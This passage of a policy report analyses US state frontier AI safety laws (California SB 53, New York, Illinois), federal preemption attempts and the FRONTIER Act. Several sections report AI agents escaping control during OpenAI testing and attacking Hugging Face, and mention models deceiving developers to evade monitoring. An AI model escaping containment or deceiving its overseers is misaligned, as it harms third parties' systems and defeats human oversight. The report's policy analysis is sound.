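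Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also write a safety framework for the Commission's AI Office. SB 53 does not prescribe a format and calls for an explanation of how companies use international standards, so one document can meet both requirements. Writing two separate frameworks would save little, because the tests and safeguards concern the same model in both places. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a copy. California's main addition is that large developers must post the framework on their websites, where people in other states can also read it.

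It is harder to show that SB 53 changed how companies test and protect their models. The legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and its only complaint was that some reported inconsistently or in too little detail. The law also lets companies meet its reporting duty with the system cards or model cards they publish with new models. For companies that already did these things, the main change was legal. A large AI developer that weakens its safety framework must now publish its reasons, whereas Airbnb could withdraw its promise to delete Americans' data without explanation.

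### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if they involve serious harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over one, for example, counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

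SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and no one has claimed damage anywhere near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The EU Code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

The public will learn little from the reports that companies file. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Some weeks after the law took effect, the Office still had not released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reported that the state's Justice Department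 was seeking $4.3 million for new duties that included enforcing SB 53.

Employees may be a better source of information than the companies' own reports. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish safety staff who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules protect only employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who learns of a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

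### Federal rules that California would accept

SB 53 lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules counts as complying with California's. Breaking the designated rules violates California law, so the state could enforce guidance that is voluntary under federal law.

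The option does not extend to the safety framework, the transparency reports or the whistleblower rules. A company that followed a federal standard on all of these would still have to produce the documents California requires, unless Congress displaced the state law. SB 53 also overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. California's leaders have resisted this kind of preemption by Congress.

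### How New York and Illinois borrowed from California

In his signing message, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states and wrote of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California passed SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted the resemblance between the two, so California may also have borrowed from New York.

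Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, as complaining that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, she approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

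According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, while the final law uses California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also adopted the idea of accepting federal rules for incident reports. It kept a shorter deadline for those reports, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. New York's law also provides for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3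 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the software company Airia. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modeled in significant part on California's and New York's. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also presents it as based on those two laws, without objecting to that.

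| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, with the same contents as California's | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
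| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General for some duties | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The RAISE Act that Hochul approved in December 2025 required an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer had to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, publish a redacted version and send it to the state's homeland security agency. New York's final law has no audit requirement. In Illinois, a developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's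 emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The similarity suggests that Illinois revived a clause that New York had dropped, although SB 1047 had also called for outside audits and may have influenced both.

Most state privacy laws were copied from Virginia's, which Amazon had drafted and which was milder than California's. Illinois and New York, by contrast, started from California's text on frontier AI, and each made it stricter in at least one respect. Three states in under a year is a small sample, however, and all three had Democratic governors, while a bill in Republican Utah failed. More states could soon follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections.

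Lawyers already treat the three laws together. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to plan how to fit the Illinois duties into their compliance programs for California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will operate the same systems in those states and everywhere else. That description fits the published documents, which anyone can read. But a regulator in Ohio gains no power to enforce the laws, and incident reports go only to the states that require them.

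### Developers' positions on the bills

Technology industry groups and several of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047. So did Nancy Pelosi, who two years earlier had kept a federal privacy bill from the House floor because it would have weakened California's law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of researchers to study the subject, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, revised SB 53 to match their report, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

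Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored SB 53. It passed the state Senate 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It mainly required large developers to publish information that the leading ones already published, so they had far less to lose from it than from SB 1047.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal and says that OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024. That bill must be SB 1047, because Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until 2025.

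OpenAI had its own reasons for the request. It had already promised to strengthen its safeguards, and a legal duty would make its competitors pay for similar ones. It also described state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. David Vogel's account of the California effect predicts this kind of lobbying.

### The new laws on auditors

The Illinois law leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, so the quality of the audit depends on the developer's choice. California passed two laws in 2026 that address this problem. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

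Both laws regulate the auditors. A duty for developers to use them is one of the changes that a four-person panel of experts recommended to Newsom on 18 November 2026. The panel also proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit organization that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so as to keep getting work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several proposals that would repair gaps in SB 53:

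- Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Contractors and former employees would have whistleblower protection.
- Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to it.

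If California adopted all of these proposals, it would require more than New York or Illinois does, and in several respects more than SB 1047 would have. This is a large change for Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might give the public "a false sense of security". He is widely expected to run for president, and he presents the proposals as a contrast with President Trump, who leaves AI companies to police themselves. Newsom leaves office in January, and the legislature could introduce bills from 7 December, so most of the decisions will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. During his campaign, Becerra supported one small part of the package, public funding for a state computing center.

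### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

The lawsuit relies on laws older than SB 53. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not the penalty section of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for testing, tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI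 failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The older laws offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for a developer's own violations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in this case he is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Neither legal theory requires a death. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

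These allegations are unproven. If Bonta proves that OpenAI ignored its own policies, the case will be strong evidence that requiring the company to publish safety promises did not by itself make it keep them, because the attack happened six months after SB 53 took effect.

A court order could also help people outside California. When the state settled with General Motors and Lyft over privacy, the companies could limit the changes to Californians. But OpenAI could not sensibly contain its agents more securely only for Californians, because an agent that escapes from a test can attack a server anywhere.

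### Regulating the developers at home

California regulates the privacy practices of companies around the world because they have customers in the state. It has a second basis for regulating frontier AI, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. The California Governor's Office announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) puts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

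SB 53's definitions depend on training a model and do not mention sales to Californians. The EU can order a company to withdraw a product, but it has a weaker claim over research done in San Francisco that never reaches a European customer. The tests, the managers who approve them and many of the employees who might report a problem are in California.

Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that does not come from AI law. In 2025 he was one of the officials who had to approve the company's restructuring, and he obtained a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarizes a Politico report on the agreement.

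California has had trouble getting information from OpenAI even though the company is based there. Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The EU's AI Office also found the company's first documents insufficient.

California also depends on these companies far more than the EU does. AI firms in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the national total, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. Unlike the European Commission, a governor has to weigh safety rules against that income. The industry's importance to the state was a large part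 of the argument against SB 1047.

A developer could also move its headquarters, or only its most sensitive research, to a state without such a law, whereas a car buyer in Los Angeles does not leave California because emissions rules tighten. If the developer kept selling its models to Californians, California would still have a strong claim to regulate those models. The state's claim over a model that the company trained, tested and used entirely in Texas would be much weaker, even though SB 53's definitions would cover the company. The proposed limits on using AI to design AI would be the easiest to avoid by moving, because they apply to a company's internal research and not to anything it sells.

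## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A developer that dislikes California's safety law can move its research elsewhere or ask Congress to override the law. Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws since 2025, but Congress had not passed a statute to do so by the start of December 2026. The administration got further by pressuring individual states.

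### From a Senate vote to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made this moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium would have set aside state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Its opponents included Democrats, social conservatives and parents' groups.

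President Trump tried again that November, asking House Republicans to put a ban in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, or to "pass a separate Bill". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed the party was considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a $42.5 billion broadband program that funds purposes other than building networks. Five months earlier the Senate had voted down a similar condition on broadband money.

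On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. That month, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*, House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which Democrats might support.

Some Republicans who opposed the ten-year moratorium accept preemption if federal duties come with it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to remove the moratorium. According to a summary from her office, her own proposal would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also displace state laws on how frontier developers manage that risk.

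### The three-year freeze in the June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while states could still regulate how people use the models. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months.

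According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on labeling AI-generated content. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Roll Call notes that the text itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's office added that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

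Two business groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that critics of the draft's preemption clause included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had run an earlier AI task force with Obernolte.

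On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were concerned about the line between developing a model and using it. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. Even if the company lost, the state would spend money defending the law and might suspend enforcement until the case ended.

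The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its drafters split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules on frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Which measures can displace state law

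While Congress considered the draft, the Federal Trade Commission responded to another part of the executive order, which had asked it to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The proposed text describes a law like Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems, as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

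An act of Congress can displace state law, and so can a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to write. An executive order addressed to federal officials cannot, and in a policy statement an agency only explains how it interprets the statutes it enforces. EPIC is therefore right that the FTC cannot override Colorado's law by issuing a policy statement.

A court could still accept the theory behind the statement. The FTC Act forbids deception, so a state law that forced a company to deceive its customers would conflict with the Act and be preempted. The executive order made this argument about state laws that would make developers alter truthful answers. The theory fits the frontier safety laws poorly, because a company that publishes its safety framework deceives nobody, and California's law penalizes misleading statements about compliance.

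| Measure | Date | Power over state law | Position by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | July 2025 | Would have blocked enforcement under the House version | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Amendment to the defense bill | November 2025 | Would have displaced state laws if passed | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | None directly, but it directs lawsuits and withholds money | No ruling on the task force's case |
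| White House framework | March 2026 | None, because it is a proposal to Congress | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Would displace state laws on development for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | None, unless a court accepts its reading of the FTC Act | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Would displace state law on three subjects | Trahan was rewriting it |

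Under the funding condition, a state can keep its AI law if it gives up the money. It is doubtful that the president can impose this condition, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to set the terms of federal grants, and an agency can add only terms that Congress has authorized. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to the administration's efforts.

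### Interstate commerce and the pork case

The task force can also argue that a state AI law is unconstitutional even without a federal law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. This rule is called the dormant commerce clause. A developer sells the same model in all fifty states, so a strict rule in one state can affect business in the others.

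The Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state consumes about 13 percent of the country's pork but raises few pigs, so most of the farmers who would have to change their barns were in other states. The producers first argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

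The producers also argued that the law burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited Californians. They lost this claim five to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden, and others thought judges could not weigh the cost of barns against the moral value of treating pigs better. Five justices, including the four dissenters, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six were willing to keep some form of the test that weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. A company could therefore still bring such a claim against a state AI law.

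The claim would be weak against the current frontier AI laws. They don't favor local companies, and most of the developers with the heaviest duties are based in California. One safety framework can satisfy both California and New York, so compliance costs much less than rebuilding barns.

A developer would have a better argument about territory. The pork law in *Ross* applied only to meat sold in California, but SB 53 does not depend on sales there. The opinion distinguished a state's control over its own market from direct regulation of transactions with no connection to the state. A company that trained and used a model entirely in Texas could cite that distinction if California demanded its safety framework.

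The Constitution also gives some protection against state rules that conflict with each other. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally use the same mudguards in both states. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not conflict in this way, because a developer can comply with all three by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and the audit requirement that only one of them imposes.

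No federal court had endorsed the administration's case by late November 2026. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 was a Republican bill much like California's law. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once worked in sales at Google, wrote it, and it covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Developers earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent.

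On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia says he withdrew it. The letter had no legal force, and HB 286 may have failed for other reasons. But the bill had met no opposition in committee, and legislators from the president's party had an obvious reason to listen to him.

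Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. The result can't show how much voters cared about AI, but it is some evidence that a Republican legislator can defy the White House on this subject and keep the support of Republican voters.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. According to EPIC, the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

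The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the repeal. Polis had signed the original law with public reservations, the legislature had already postponed it, and businesses had been asking for changes for two years. The repeal ended the dispute without a judgment, so other states did not learn whether a similar law would survive in court.

The administration could not stop states whose leaders wanted these laws. New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier AI laws. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

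### What Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with a much narrower preemption clause than the one in their June draft. Section 9(b) would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and verification, or disclosure about catastrophic risks.

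The bill does not define "new". The word could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would leave existing state laws in force, or any obligation beyond those in the federal act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause, so the sponsors intended the wider meaning. But judges start with the words of a statute, and a state could reasonably argue that a law already in force is not new.

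| State rule | Likely effect of Section 9, if it reaches existing laws |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks in all three states | Displaced |
| Incident reports to state offices | Displaced |
| California's regular summaries of risks from internal use | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Survives, because it is not one of the three areas |
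| California's registry and standards for AI auditors | Survives to the extent that it binds auditors rather than developers |
| Training data summaries under California's AB 2013 | Mostly survives, though the June draft would have displaced it |
| California's consumer protection and nuisance suit against OpenAI | Survives, because those laws apply to all businesses |

Section 9 also preserves state laws that protect minors from harm by AI, state rules for people and companies that use AI systems, and states' control over their own purchases. Fiefia could therefore keep the child protection plan in his Utah bill but would lose most of the rest.

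The clause on incident reporting is broader than the other two. The bill ties disclosure and audits to catastrophic risk, which it defines by reference to frontier models, but its incident clause covers safety or security incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. If a state required the developer of a small medical model to report dangerous failures, the developer could claim that Section 9 barred the rule, even though the federal act would not require the developer to report to anyone.

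Section 9 does not mention some of the stronger measures that California's expert panel recommended in November, such as an emergency shutdown or limits on the use of AI to design new AI. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme, as Honda successfully argued about airbags. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes this the only way for federal officials to act on that ground, but it does not mention state officials.

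In return, the federal duties would be stronger than California's. All large developers would face a yearly independent audit. The biggest would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether they had reduced a model's risks enough for its benefits to outweigh them. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $10 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the rules themselves. The bill would also cover heavily funded start-ups below California's revenue threshold, because it counts a developer as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years.

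The exchange is therefore better for the public than the one in the House Republicans' privacy bill, which would replace the strictest state laws with weaker federal ones. According to Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed its preemption clause during seven weeks of consultation, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the clause in the June draft, supports the act.

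The bill might leave up to a year in which neither state nor federal law requires developers to publish a framework. They would have that long after enactment to publish one, while Section 9 has no start date of its own and would presumably take effect at once. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws kept until their replacements are ready.

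Section 9 also has no end date. The June draft would have displaced more state law, but its freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress voted to keep it. If the FRONTIER Act's rules became outdated, states could not add to them in the three areas unless Congress repealed or amended the act.

### The change after the elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The outline changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so states could keep or pass stricter laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

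Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Obernolte had told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its introduction and referral to committees on 23 July. Like the House Republicans' privacy bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

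Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective. That is easy when one law allows 15 days to report an incident and another allows 72 hours. It is harder if a state requires developers to publish details of their security tests, because disclosure informs the public but may also help an attacker. HIPAA requires a similar comparison for state health privacy rules. Trahan's outline would work best if the final text specified who makes the comparison and how.

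A clearly written federal floor would also help states defend their laws against the interstate commerce argument. Congress can permit state laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, if it makes its intention unmistakable. A clause saying only that the act does not preempt stricter state laws might not be enough.

### One national rulebook or fifty

The case for a federal ceiling is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer tests and safeguards one model that people use in every state, and a cyberattack by an escaped agent can cross the country in seconds. If each state could set its own limits on training, the strictest state's limits would in practice apply to people in other states, who have no vote there. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption,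 thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Industry groups put more weight on cost. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. For example, he says, some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it.

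About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that the government would tax the gains. If state laws have little effect on adoption, most of the savings disappear. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of three similar laws whose heaviest duties fall on a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

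This is a problem for the industry's argument, because most of the patchwork comes from rules on how businesses use AI, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. A small company that uses AI to screen job applicants in ten states would still have to follow ten states' hiring laws. In July, when the bill still had a ceiling, Trahan's office published praise for it from nine organizations, and CCIA was not among them. CCIA would have less reason to support a bill with a floor.

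Opponents of a ceiling rely mainly on Congress's record, as they do over privacy, and AI changes faster than the data trade. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. States can also test ideas before Congress adopts them, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Its framework, incident reports and definition of catastrophic risk closely follow California's law, and its annual compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. If a ceiling had been in place since 2025, there would have been no state laws to copy.

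Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, is open to a national standard. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to settle direct conflicts case by case. If the federal law were strong enough, he argues, it would become the common standard without a clause overriding state laws. The frontier laws partly support this argument, since New York and Illinois converged on California's text without a federal order, though they also added requirements of their own. Butler's approach would give companies less certainty about next year's rules than a federal ceiling on state rules would.

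The choice between a floor and a ceiling depends largely on how far one trusts Congress to revise its rules. A ceiling would be reasonable if Congress or a federal agency updated the standard whenever a new danger appeared. The FRONTIER Act would allow some of this by letting a Commerce Department official rewrite the minimum requirements for safety frameworks each year. But that official would answer to a president, and the present administration opposed Utah's modest bill as "unfixable". A floor would protect against a federal regulator that does too little, but it would also let some states ask for too much.

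At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither side expected a comprehensive federal AI law soon. Butler did not expect one within a year, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, and Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers will have to comply with them before the new Congress can vote on any bill to replace them.

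## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions that let privacy law spread

Most Americans live outside California, New York and Illinois, and so far no federal law requires frontier developers to test their models or publish safety frameworks. These Americans can benefit from AI laws passed elsewhere in the same ways they benefited from the GDPR. A company can extend a rule to them without being required to, or their own legislature can copy it. Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect provide a way to compare frontier AI with privacy.

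| Condition | Privacy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Few large American companies could give up Europe or California | Developers sell in both, but launch some products late in Europe |
| Regulatory capacity | Many regulators, uneven enforcement and a few very large fines | A small AI Office that has not yet fined a developer, and state laws that are new or not yet in force |
| Strictness | Europe is stricter than California on most points, and California is stricter than most other states | Europe is stricter on some duties, and the three states on others |
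| Whether the regulated can leave | Users stay where they are, and the rules protect them there | Users stay, but a developer can move its research or keep a model in-house |
| Splitting the standard by region | Easy for written rights, harder for software design | Hard for the trained model, easy for safeguards, features and launch dates |

### Market size, capacity and strictness

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three estimates of the EU's share of the world AI market. The estimates were about 20 percent based on 2021 spending, 22 percent using the European Commission's method, and 15 percent based on the EU's share of the world economy. They settled on at least 15 percent. The figures predate ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the market for frontier models.

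They also separated two effects of market size. Companies have reason to stay in a market that is large in absolute terms, and they have reason to follow its rules everywhere if it makes up a large share of their sales, because few customers remain to justify making a laxer version. The first effect is clearer than the second in Europe's influence over AI developers. A developer with four fifths of its sales elsewhere has good reason to stay in Europe, but also to sell a laxer version to everyone else if it can make one cheaply.

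Developers release most of their models in Europe. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study's finding that 11 percent of advanced language model releases were late or blocked there compared with the United States. The study attributed this to data protection rules, so the figure is weak evidence of how developers respond to the AI Act.

Regulatory capacity is weaker for AI than it was for privacy. National regulators had decades of experience with data protection when the GDPR took effect, while the AI Office is new and small. Siegmann and Anderljung note that capacity also includes the ability to write clear rules, which are cheaper to follow. The EU was slow to write them for AI models, publishing its Code of Practice only 23 days before the duties began.

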